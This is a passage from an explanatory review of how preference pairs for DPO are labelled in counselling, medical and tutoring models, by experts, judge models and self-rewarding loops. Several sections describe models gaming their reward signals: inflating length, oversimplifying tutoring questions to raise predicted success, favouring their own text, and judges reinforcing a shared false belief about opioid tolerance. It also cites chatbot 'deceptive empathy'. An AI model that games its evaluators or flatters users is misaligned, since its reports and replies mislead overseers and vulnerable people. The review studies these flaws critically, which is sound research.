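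The evaluators came from the same course staff as the labellers and chose according to their own teaching preferences, so the comparison is good evidence that the model learned what this staff likes. Woodrow and colleagues did not measure whether students learned more from the model's comments. The model also did not pick up the assistants' habit of suggesting how to improve. GPT-4o scored comments for such suggestions from 0 to 1, and the assistants' comments averaged 0.32, GPT-4o's own 0.23 and the DPO model's 0.16.

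At most four assistants supplied the labels for a training round, because each assignment had two to four problems and a single assistant graded each problem. If one of them disliked long explanations, all the labels for that problem would favour short ones, and there was no second grader to reveal the bias.

### Clinicians at the AI laboratories

According to *PrivMedChat*, the use of clinicians' preferences in health care is limited because collecting them is expensive and ethically complex. Large AI laboratories can afford more clinicians, but they do not always make clear how they use the clinicians' judgements in training.

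Google trained the reward model for AMIE, its experimental system for medical conversations, on 4,483 preference pairs, according to *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025). Google attributes 2,043 of these to clinical experts and the rest to Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as a judge. For 470 of the expert pairs, a person read a case summary and a conversation up to the patient's latest message, then chose between a reply from AMIE and one from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each of the other 1,573 pairs matches a human expert's advice on a cardiology or breast cancer case with AMIE's. Google lists a human rater for these too, but also states that the expert's response is "by default the better response".

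A default label comes from how the pair was constructed, even when an expert wrote the chosen text. On this reading, only the 470 pairs, about one in ten of the total, clearly record a person's choice between two replies. For the cardiology pairs, Google's researchers sensibly rewrote AMIE's answers to match the experts' shorter, more specific style, which made it harder for the reward model to succeed by detecting who wrote each answer.

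OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to work on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated the safety of model responses or advised on the general approach. Either the ratings or the ideal replies could have supplied preference pairs, but OpenAI does not say that they did.

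OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June 2026. Their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. A rubric applies one physician's judgement to responses the physician never saw, but it loses whatever the physician could not put into words.

The same account suggests that an expert's answer isn't better by default. OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher on every criterion and found fewer failures, such as missed warning signs, in them. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the panel may share standards with the physicians whose feedback shaped the model. Even so, a developer who marks every physician's answer as chosen risks training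 a strong model to give weaker replies.

### Harms that experts notice and context they lack

Expert labellers are especially valuable when a reply is harmful but sounds kind. HealthDay's *AI Therapist?* (2026) describes a Brown University study in which trained peer counsellors held practice sessions with GPT, Claude and Llama models told to act as therapists. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the models' responses, and the study identified 15 ethical risks. Some replies reinforced harmful beliefs or mishandled suicidal thoughts. Others showed what the researchers call deceptive empathy, using phrases such as "I understand" without really understanding the person's feelings.

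ChatThero's therapist protocol has no separate criterion for safety, so therapists who notice that a reply is harmful have no dedicated place to record it. A dangerous reply could even earn credit for empathy if it included a well-placed "I understand". A conscientious therapist would probably still reject the reply because its strategy was wrong. The label would then be right, but developers would learn about the danger only if the therapist mentioned it in the rationale.

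Experts also get tired. A reviewer comparing LearnLM with GPT-4o read an average of about 3,300 words of tutoring across the two conversations, plus the pupil's messages, and then completed several questionnaires. If OpenAI's current network of about 260 physicians did all 700,000 of its reviews, each physician did roughly 2,700. A tired labeller may begin to choose the longer or warmer reply, and the change would not be visible in the training file. Developers can check for this by repeating some early pairs late in a session and comparing the labels.

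Experts trained in different schools of therapy may prefer different replies. A CBT therapist might want the wedding guest to examine the thought that one night won't matter, whereas a motivational interviewer might want to explore his mixed feelings first. Neither is wrong, but a model trained on labels from only one of them will learn that school's preferences as if the whole field shared them. A shared rubric may not remove such differences. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) used the same rubric and still differed systematically, most of all on replies about suicide and self-harm.

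Another weakness of preference pairs is that experts usually judge only a single turn. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. A good therapist's response may also depend on a plan, or on something the client said weeks earlier. An expert who sees only a short extract cannot tell whether the therapist deliberately left a painful subject alone or missed a chance to raise it.

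In *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven mental health professionals compared real therapists' turns with GPT-5.2's replies in short extracts from therapy. They rated the model's replies 5.30 on average for overall therapeutic quality and the therapists' turns 3.52. They also judged 90% of the model's replies, but only 38% of the therapists' turns, to be consistent with acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people to act on their values without first getting rid of painful feelings. In Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, practitioners nearly always preferred the counsellor's turn, but the alternative there was a reply with a deliberate fault.

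GPT-5.2 may have written better replies, or its replies may have worked well in isolation while the therapists were continuing a treatment that the raters could not see. The *Mind Companion* comparison covered only ten pairs of responses and cannot show which explanation is right. Repeating it with a case summary beside each extract, as Google provided for AMIE's 470 dialogue pairs, would show how much of the model's lead depends on the missing context.

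## How a separate judge model labels the pairs

Because expert time is scarce, many developers use a judge model for labelling, which can score tens of thousands of replies against a rubric. Whether its labels measure good practice depends on the rubric's criteria, how the judge applies them and how the developers turn scores into pairs. PsyCoPref, the counselling dataset with replies from 20 models, is a useful example because *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) describes each step and includes a check of the labels by therapists.

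### From a client's message to a preference pair

Zhang and colleagues began with 26,483 client messages from existing counselling datasets. The messages average 366 characters and cover 42 topics, from anxiety to workplace conflict. Only 529, or 2%, concern self-harm, domestic violence or eating disorders. For each message, the researchers drew four models at random from the pool of 20 and told each to answer as a professional psychotherapist.

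GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, which the researchers had written with experts in social work and psychiatry. Four are basic requirements: a reply should show empathy, address the client's specific situation, be clear and concise, and avoid harmful content. Under the other three, which come from counselling theory, a reply should encourage clients to explore their own thoughts, support their autonomy and confidence, and suit their stage of change. For example, a client who is unsure about changing needs help exploring their motives, while one who has already changed needs help avoiding relapse. The reflection offered to Jerry should score higher on these three principles than the offer of an assessment.

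The scoring prompt shows all four replies together and covers one principle at a time, so each message takes seven passes. The judge scores each reply before writing a rationale. Language models write from left to right, so the rationale cannot have influenced the score it justifies.

The seven scores count equally towards a reply's average. Two replies form a training pair only if their averages differ by at least 1, and the higher-scoring reply becomes the chosen one. The four replies to each message can be paired in six ways, so the 23,192 messages set aside for training could have produced 139,152 pairs. The threshold left 34,329, about a quarter. For the test set, the researchers took only the best and worst replies to each of the other 3,291 messages and applied the same threshold, which left 2,324 pairs.

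Dropping close pairs removes the labels most likely to be arbitrary. But the threshold applies only to the difference between the two average scores. Replies averaging 2.5 and 1.5 qualify, as do replies averaging 4.5 and 3.5, so the chosen reply can still be mediocre.

### What an average can hide

Equal weights cause a more serious problem. Take the man from the earlier example who is six weeks off opioids and expects to meet his old friends at a wedding. One reply told him that he had earned a night off and knew his own limits. Suppose a longer version also reflects how lonely the six weeks have been and asks what the evening means to him. A rival reply says only that his tolerance has dropped, that his old dose could kill him, and that he should call his clinic before Saturday. A judge might score them like this (the scores are invented):

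| Principle | Warm permission | Plain warning |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 5 | 3 |
| Relevance to the client | 5 | 3 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
| Avoiding harm | 1 | 5 |
| Self-exploration | 4 | 2 |
| Autonomy and confidence | 5 | 3 |
| Stage of change | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **4.14** | **3.14** |

The averages differ by exactly 1, so the pair enters the training set with the dangerous reply marked as chosen. The harm principle moves the average by 0.57 in favour of the warning, but small advantages on the other six principles add up to 1.57 in favour of the dangerous reply. DPO would then make this warm, permissive reply more probable.

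GPT-4o might also penalise the danger under other principles, for example by marking the reply down for misjudging the client's stage of change. Such pairs may therefore be rare, but the scoring rule does not prevent them. Zhang and colleagues accept that the weights should ideally depend on the clinical case.

A simple fix is to prevent other qualities from offsetting a safety violation. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-jp-4* for the safety prompts used to train their general models. Their prompt tells the judge to give a response 1 or 2 out of 5 if any part of it contains a safety violation, even if the rest is safe and useful. Only a response scoring above 3 can be the chosen response in a pair, so the warm permission would be ineligible.

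### What the two therapists confirmed

To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues hired two psychotherapists through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them 200 random pairs from the dataset. One therapist agreed with the label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 pairs, or 87%. On these pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the therapists about as often as they agreed with each other.

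If the therapists named a winner in every pair, these three totals imply that both accepted the label on 164 pairs, exactly one accepted it on 26, and both rejected it on 10. That last group, 5% of the sample, contains the clearest errors. In Zhou and colleagues' study, practitioners unanimously rejected about 4% of the labels assigned by construction, so the two methods had similar rates of clear error, although the pairs and the number of reviewers differed.

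The 88.5% figure covers only pairs that passed the threshold, so the therapists saw none of the closer pairs it removed. Replies whose averages differ by a full point are usually easy to tell apart. The retained pairs are the right sample for assessing PsyCoPref as training data, because the discarded pairs are not used in training. But the figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would rank two counselling replies of similar quality.

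*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) compares its judge with clinicians on 100 test questions, selected to keep the judge's full mix of verdicts. Clinicians could record ties, and the paper reports agreement among the clinicians as well as between the clinicians and the judge.

### One model as labeller and examiner

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models on the pairs using either ordinary DPO on PsyCoPref or repeated DPO. In repeated DPO, the model wrote eight new replies to each message, a reward model trained on PsyCoPref ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's replies to the test messages against its own replies. The table gives the win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first with no limit on length and then with an instruction to keep replies about as long as GPT-4o's.

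| Training | Win rate against GPT-4o, any length | Win rate, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on PsyCoPref | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Repeated DPO | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Length explains much of this. At similar length, the model trained by ordinary DPO only matched GPT-4o, and of the four trained models (two sizes, two methods), only the larger one with repeated DPO beat it.

The 87% figure could also be criticised as circular, as ChatThero's motivation scores could. GPT-4o supplied the original labels, the reward model learned from them, and GPT-4o judged the result. Another bias could have lowered the figure, since the rival replies were GPT-4o's own and judges may favour their own writing.

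To test GPT-4o as a judge, the therapists compared 200 pairs of replies from the trained model and GPT-4o in shuffled order, half of them written under the length limit. Their judgements matched GPT-4o's in 82.5% of cases. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because GPT-4o preferred the trained model in about 82% of comparisons across the two length settings. If the therapists preferred it equally often, they would agree with GPT-4o about 70% of the time even if their choices were independent, and with a judge that always picked the trained model about 82% of the time. The 82.5% agreement is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o can identify the particular cases in which the trained model did worse.

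The therapists' preferences are a better answer to this criticism because they do not depend on GPT-4o's reliability as an evaluator. The two therapists clearly preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's labels in both length settings and on nearly every principle. The main exception was clarity when there was no length limit, because the trained model wrote longer replies.

Those two people had also checked the labels, and they used the same seven principles to compare replies to single messages, so their preference cannot reveal a fault in the principles. In one of the study's showcase examples, a client describes months of fearing that relatives want to kill them and that strangers have poisoned their food, and suspects "something more" than anxiety. The trained model's reply asks about other symptoms and offers grounding techniques, and Zhang and colleagues praise its empathy and its detailed,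 collaborative questions. Neither this reply nor GPT-4o's suggests a psychiatric assessment, although persecutory fears can be an early sign of psychosis. None of the seven principles covers whether a reply recognises that a client may need more than counselling, so a reply can score well without doing so.

### What 98% accuracy measures

The reward models trained on PsyCoPref look even stronger than the dialogue model. On the 2,324 test pairs, the 3-billion-parameter version picked the preferred reply 98.1% of the time and the 8-billion version 97.8%. Four general language models, asked to pick the better reply without training on the dataset, scored between 78% and 88%. Three leading general reward models scored 58%, 69% and 87%, so ranking high on general benchmarks did not guarantee even moderate agreement with the counselling labels.

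Because GPT-4o also labelled the test pairs, the 98% means that a small model can learn to reproduce GPT-4o's scoring almost perfectly when the gap between two replies is large. The scoring can then be repeated cheaply during training. But the 98% doesn't measure how often the reward model is right about counselling. If therapists agreed with the test labels as often as they did with the 200 they checked, a reward model that departs from 2% of the labels would agree with a therapist on between 86% and 91% of pairs, and it would reproduce most of the labels that a therapist would reject.

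As in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, some of the accuracy may come from recognising the source of a reply. Some models in the pool won far more often than others, and those from institutions outside English-speaking countries lost more often. The source would be a much weaker clue in repeated DPO, where the reward model ranked eight replies from the same model.

The labels seem to reflect more than GPT-4o's preferences in counselling. When Zhang and colleagues added PsyCoPref to a general preference dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 83.6% to 86.1%. The larger model gained 0.6 points.

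### Adding a predicted outcome

A rubric assesses the reply itself, but a tutor's question also matters for what the pupil does next. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, put both into the label. For each point in a mathematics tutoring dialogue, they collected four candidate replies: one from the human tutor, one from GPT-4o and two from smaller Llama models. Each candidate received the score

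$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,r$$

Here $y$ is the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct, and $r$ is GPT-4o's overall rating of the reply, rescaled from 0 to 1. The rating reflects six criteria, including whether the reply is accurate, identifies the student's error and avoids giving away the final answer. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so prediction and rating count equally. Two candidates form a pair if their scores differ by more than 0.1. This rule produced 9,662 training pairs.

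One of the study's test dialogues shows how the prediction can decide a label. Chloe buys strawberries at \$50 a dozen and sells them at \$30 for half a dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract what she paid. GPT-4o's reply works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total profit. The trained tutor's reply asks only, "how much is \$50 divided by 2?" GPT-4o rated both replies 10 out of 10, but the predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 for the first and 0.84 for the second. Their combined scores are

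$$0.5 \times 0.59 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.795 \qquad 0.5 \times 0.84 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.92$$

The difference is 0.125, so if both replies had been training candidates, the simpler question would have become the chosen reply purely because of the prediction. That choice is defensible because GPT-4o's reply does half of the student's work. But almost anyone who can do the arithmetic will answer the simpler question correctly, whether or not they understand profit. Scarlatos and colleagues included the rubric partly to discourage oversimplified questions, yet none of its six criteria concerns difficulty. They report that the trained tutor raised its predicted success mainly by setting more concrete, manageable tasks. Most required some thought, but some were simple arithmetic.

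The predicted chance of a correct answer averaged 0.65 for the trained tutor, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. On the rubric, the trained tutor and GPT-4o were almost equal, at 9.37 and 9.40 out of 10, while the human tutors scored 6.97. These figures have the same weakness as PsyCoPref's win rate, because the student predictor and GPT-4o that produced them had also supplied the training labels. The predictor is also only moderately accurate. Given one turn that led to a correct answer and one that did not, it ranks them in the right order about 76% of the time. Even that figure comes from dialogues in which crowdworkers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students.

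In a small human check, two volunteer university students assessed 50 points in 10 dialogues without knowing who had written each reply. On average, they ranked the trained tutor's replies as the most likely to lead to a correct answer and rated them highest on the rubric, at 8.55 against 8.07 for GPT-4o. But the two volunteers' rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship, and their rubric ratings correlated at 0.15. Such noise does not by itself favour one tutor, but it does mean that the volunteers had little shared idea of which reply would help, so their average is a poor test of whether the labels were right. Scarlatos and colleagues say the biggest limitation is the absence of real students.

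### Simulating the rest of the conversation

In counselling, a reply's benefit may appear only several turns later. Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, therefore labelled replies by simulating what followed. They trained Llama-2-7B in motivational interviewing, using simulated clients played by GPT-3.5 who wanted to stop smoking or lose weight. At each of its turns, the counsellor model wrote several replies. In one version of the method, each reply was followed by five more simulated turns. GPT-3.5 also acted as the judge, filling in two questionnaires about each resulting conversation. The reply with the highest average score was labelled chosen and the one with the lowest was labelled rejected, provided that their averages differed by at least 0.1. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply.

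This labels a reply by its simulated consequences. The other version of the method simulated no further turns, so GPT-3.5 scored the conversation right after the reply, as in ordinary judging. The untrained model's final score was 3.45. The best of seven training rounds reached 3.78 without simulated turns and 3.98 with them. The advantage of simulating turns was statistically significant only on the questionnaire about the working relationship between client and therapist, not for the final score or for satisfaction with the session.

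The labels were probably noisy. Each reply had only one simulated future, so a chance remark by the simulated client could decide which reply won. The threshold does little to filter out this noise. The satisfaction questionnaire has five questions and makes up half of the final score, so changing one answer by a single point shifts the total by 0.1, which is enough to create a pair. PsyCoPref, by contrast, requires a total gap of at least seven points between two replies across the seven principles.

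The questionnaires also measure how satisfied the client was, whether the therapist seemed warm and whether it shared its feelings, rather than skill in motivational interviewing. One item gives the therapist a higher score for taking charge of the conversation, although counsellors using this method are supposed to resist steering. Baruch and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with human assessments as validation, but describe the correlation as moderate. Since GPT-3.5 played the clients and scored the sessions in both training and testing, the results show that the counsellor model learned to satisfy GPT-3.5's simulated clients.

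### Setting a minimum standard

Developers of general models have settled on a simpler method, and LLM-jp-4 is a recent, well-documented example. Its developers sampled four responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst, after excluding pairs of very unequal length. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the judge. Liu and colleagues ruled out GPT-4o, Claude and Llama for building training data because their terms could restrict the release of models trained on the output. Licences can therefore limit a developer's choice of judge, even when another model would give more valid labels.

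For most prompts, the judge wrote a brief justification and then scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. Pairs qualified only if the scores differed by at least 2 and the better response scored above 6. The minimum score, which PsyCoPref lacks, excludes pairs in which both responses are poor. The procedure yielded 154,561 pairs for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model and 144,131 for the larger one.

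A minimum score is useful only if scores mean the same thing from one judge to another. In the motivational interviewing study, Chen and colleagues had judges from two model families decide whether replies stayed focused on the client's goal, a quality on which their trained human coders had also barely agreed. The two judges reached a kappa of 0.331, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and one was consistently harsher. The researchers then revised the rubric to require the judge to support its score with a quotation, because a person can check a quotation against the reply more easily than an overall impression.

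In another check, which needed no new human labels, they had a judge score real therapists' responses to sustain talk from sessions known to be of high or poor quality. Attunement scores were much higher in the good sessions, averaging 1.56 against 0.49 in the poor ones. Therapists in the poor sessions tended to push the goal while neglecting the client, and they scored slightly higher for keeping the goal in view. The poor sessions would therefore have scored higher on a rubric that measured only this.

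### When the order of the replies decides the label

A judge that compares two replies may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured this position bias in 21 judge models by showing each pair in both orders. Their measure is how far the first position's share of wins departs from one half. On general chat questions, it was 0.045 for GPT-4o, 0.037 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. When identical comparisons were repeated, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency, the highest of the models tested, even though many of its labels reflected the order of the replies.

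The size and direction of a judge model's position bias can change from one task to another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, the same model usually favoured the second response when order affected its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little position bias in Norman and colleagues' test but a strong preference for the second response in *BayesJudge*. Developers of a counselling system therefore need to measure the bias on counselling replies, using the prompt they intend to use.

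The usual way to correct for order effects is to judge every pair twice, with the order reversed, and count a win only if the same reply wins both times, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026). This doubles the number of judgements and can remove a lot of data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs and found that 25% to 76% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the order changed. *DIAL* (2026) instead uses a statistical method that estimates the order effect across several judges, removes it, and then calibrates the result on a limited number of human comparisons.

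Position bias is strongest when two replies are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). PsyCoPref's one-point threshold therefore probably removed many of the labels that would have depended on the order of the replies. The threshold matters because GPT-4o was given four replies at once, and Zhang and colleagues do not report repeating the scoring in a different order.

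When a judge scores each reply on its own, as the LLM-jp-4 judge did, the order of the replies can't affect the scores. The order of the criteria or score options in the rubric still can. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a remedy that rotates the options so that each appears equally often in every position. Separate scores are also less sensitive to small differences than side-by-side comparisons. When Chen and colleagues trained a model against confrontational replies, its average attunement score rose only from 2.25 to 2.39, which was within the margin of error, but in side-by-side comparisons it had the 61% win rate on attunement mentioned earlier.

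### Length

Early judge models often rewarded longer answers, but the evidence on current ones is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, though they used a single prompt and warn against assuming that the problem has gone. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the bias more directly, using pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. Several judges, including a Llama model, preferred the longer response. Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

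Even a neutral judge can favour longer replies if the rubric gives credit for things they have more room to include. Under PsyCoPref's principles, a counselling reply earns credit for naming the client's feelings, mentioning details of the story, praising a strength and asking an open question. Brevity is only part of one of the seven principles. This may be why the trained model wrote longer replies even though GPT-4o labelled the data.

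LLM-jp-4's length filter leaves some room for this bias, and stricter matching may not be enough either. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge preferred the shorter reply in 68% of the pairs examined, and DPO made the trained model's replies much shorter. Balancing the lengths across the dataset did not help. Limiting the difference within each pair to 30 characters did not help either, because the colloquial style that the judge favoured tends to go with short replies. The researchers got better results by adding a small term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen reply. This brought the average length from 170 characters back to 213, within their target range, and kept the style. A larger weight on that term restored the length but lost the style.

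Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, penalise length and can rank a concise wrong answer above a correct one. In counselling, this could favour a curt reply to someone in distress. A useful test set for a counselling judge would therefore include both pairs in which the longer reply is better and pairs in which it is merely padded.

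## How a model labels its own responses

A developer who uses a separate judge model has to pay for it, test it for bias and comply with its licence. Self-judgement avoids this because the model in training scores its own replies, so its scoring changes along with its writing. However, a mistake the model makes when writing replies may also affect how it scores them.

### The self-rewarding loop

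Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced this method that January. They first trained Llama 2 70B to imitate 3,200 human-written answers to general requests and 1,630 worked evaluations, in which a model explains and scores a response. They kept only evaluations whose scores ranked the responses as people had. The loop then has four steps:

1. The model writes four replies to each new prompt.
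2. The same model scores each reply from 0 to 5, justifying the score before giving it. It does this three times, and the reply gets the average.
3. The highest-scoring reply becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. If their scores are equal, the developers discard the pair.
4. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, and the new version starts again at step 1.

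The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The win rates in the table come from GPT-4's judgments, and the next column shows how often the model's scores ranked two responses the same way people did.

| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average reply (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
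| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Replies more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain the higher win rate. Most of the improvement in judging came from human rankings. A model trained without the worked evaluations agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the evaluations raised this by nearly 14 points, and the two rounds of self-training added only 3 more.

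Self-training helped little with mathematics and logical reasoning. The researchers conclude that it mainly teaches a model to make better use of its existing knowledge. This is a serious limit in medicine, where the model may lack the necessary knowledge.

The scoring prompt would also need rewriting for counselling, because it gives points for information relevant to the request, for resolving the question and for expert knowledge. The reflection given to Jerry contains only what he said himself, so it could easily score lower than the offer of an assessment.

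Later projects have mostly tried to improve the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the model to judge better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge a solution step by step. *ConsistRM* (2026) builds labels from stable preferences, and it rewards critiques that agree in meaning.

### Tied scores

A judge using a short scale often gives two responses the same score. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the self-rewarding prompt on eight small models, using pairs from RewardBench in which the better response was known. The models gave the better response a higher score in only 17% to 50% of cases. Guessing would achieve 50%, but the models often gave both responses the same score, which counted as a failure, so the low figures don't mean that they preferred the worse responses.

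IPO instead asks the model whether a response is suitable and measures how strongly it leans towards "Yes":

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers. In one example, a correct program for computing Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67 and a faulty one 0.35. With this score, the same eight models picked the better response in 60% to 78% of cases.

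The comparison probably exaggerates IPO's advantage. Garg and colleagues selected the best-performing prompts for their own method, and unlike Yuan and colleagues' model, the models they tested had not learned from worked evaluations. But the training results also favoured IPO. After one round of DPO, Mistral 7B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 68.0% to 78.2% with IPO labels, 77.4% with labels from a separate reward model, and 69.6% with self-rewarding scores.

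Probabilities almost never tie exactly, so two equally good reflections might score 0.71 and 0.70. A developer who sets no minimum gap would turn that difference into a preference label. Specialised training can also make a model a worse judge. All four mathematics models that Garg and colleagues tested judged worse than a general model, perhaps because their training favoured long reasoning over yes-or-no answers.

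### A shrinking contrast

As a model improves, its worst replies improve too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, followed Llama 3.1 8B through the self-rewarding loop, using GPT-4o-mini to score the pairs. Over successive rounds, the score gap between chosen and rejected replies shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the replies became more alike.

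This matters because of how DPO updates the model. For a pair with margin $m$, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Each $\nabla_\theta$ term gives the direction of parameter change that most increases the probability of one reply. If the two replies are nearly the same, so are the directions, and the terms almost cancel. Training on the pair then changes the model very little, even if the label is right.

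The proposed remedy takes replies from different stages of training. The current model and the original model each write seven replies, and the lowest-scoring of all 14 becomes the rejected reply. The developers then train a temporary model on these pairs and sample seven more replies from it. If the best of these scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the chosen reply. After two rounds of this method, Llama 3.1 8B won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. After four ordinary rounds, which required about the same computation, it won 19.7%.

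But widening the gap this way can again make authorship a clue to the label and leave the rejected replies with faults that the current model no longer makes. The current model still scores every reply, so any systematic errors in its scoring remain.

### Two rewards that disagree

Developers can use a model trained with DPO to rank replies in two ways. They can ask it to judge the replies, or they can compare how much more or less probable each reply has become since training began. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared these two rankings in Mistral 7B over three rounds. The rankings disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

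The disagreement was almost as high on pairs the model had just trained on, where the gains should largely follow the previous round's labels. The researchers therefore think the newer judge was contradicting many of the older judge's labels.

Their remedy adds a penalty for disagreement to the loss and runs DPO only on pairs where both rankings agree. They also average the judge's answers over two prompts and both orders of the replies, and penalise length. They report a 14% improvement in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Agreement makes the labels more reliable, but both rankings come from the same model and can contain the same errors.

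### Preference for its own text

Models used as judges often favour their own writing, although the strength of this bias varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared the scores that models gave their own answers with those from other judges. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Having a model refine its own answers strengthened the bias.

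In the self-rewarding loop, the same model writes both replies, so a general preference for its own text would raise both scores and leave the label unchanged. The bias could still affect the label if it comes from a preference for familiar phrasing, which *UDA* suggests as one possible cause. The most typical of the four replies would then have an advantage. If a model answers clients like Jerry with a reflection once in 20 attempts, training on these labels could make reflections even rarer.

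A model may score its own answers highly because it grades leniently rather than because it prefers its own work. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) had three models grade answers by Qwen3-32B on the harder part of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 0.288 on average, nearly twice the 0.147 from GPT-4.1. But Kimi K2, a model from another developer, gave them 0.250. Since Kimi K2 had not written the answers, most of the gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 probably reflects lenient grading by weaker judges.

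### When the writer and the judge share an error

Suppose a model advises people recovering from opioid addiction. In 80% of its replies, it wrongly says that someone who has been off opioids for six weeks can still tolerate their old dose. In the other 20%, it correctly warns that tolerance has fallen. If developers draw two replies at random, both are false in 64% of pairs and both are correct in 4%. The share with one of each is

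$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

Only these mixed pairs can teach the model to prefer the correct advice. Suppose the same model judges them and always treats the false claim as true. It would label the false reply as chosen in every mixed pair, so 32% of all pairs would be labelled backwards. Training on these labels with DPO would make the dangerous advice more common.

The self-rewarding loop makes this worse by choosing the best and worst of four replies. The chance that four replies include both false and correct advice is $1 - 0.8^4 - 0.2^4$, or about 59%. If the false belief determines the scores, the loop produces a backwards pair for about 59% of prompts.

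Repeating the judgement doesn't help either. Suppose the judge is less consistent and applies the false belief only 80% of the time. A single judgement then mislabels 80% of the mixed pairs. A majority vote of three independent judgements produces more consistent labels, but it mislabels 90% of those pairs.

Real replies also differ in warmth, clarity and length, so a real judge would not get every mixed pair wrong. But the risk is particularly serious in specialised fields, where users may not notice a false claim. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains medical models using criteria and judgements from other models, warns that errors in either can reinforce unsafe answers.

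A model's responses and its labels can share errors about what makes a reply helpful, as well as errors of fact. If the model offers Jerry an assessment because it has learned that helpful replies propose solutions, it may give that offer the highest score for the same reason.

A separate judge helps only if it does not share the errors of the model it judges. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes a tutoring system whose developers used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge a 7-billion-parameter one, expecting a smoother training signal than the tutor could give itself. The larger model may know more, but the two come from the same family and could easily share some misconceptions about teaching.

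### When judging is easier than writing

Judging a reply is often easier than writing one, although the opioid example assumes that the model is no better at it. The model gave the correct warning in 20% of its replies, so it has some access to the right information. A direct question about tolerance might bring out that information more reliably than an open conversation with a client. In such cases, self-judgement can teach the model to give correct information more often.

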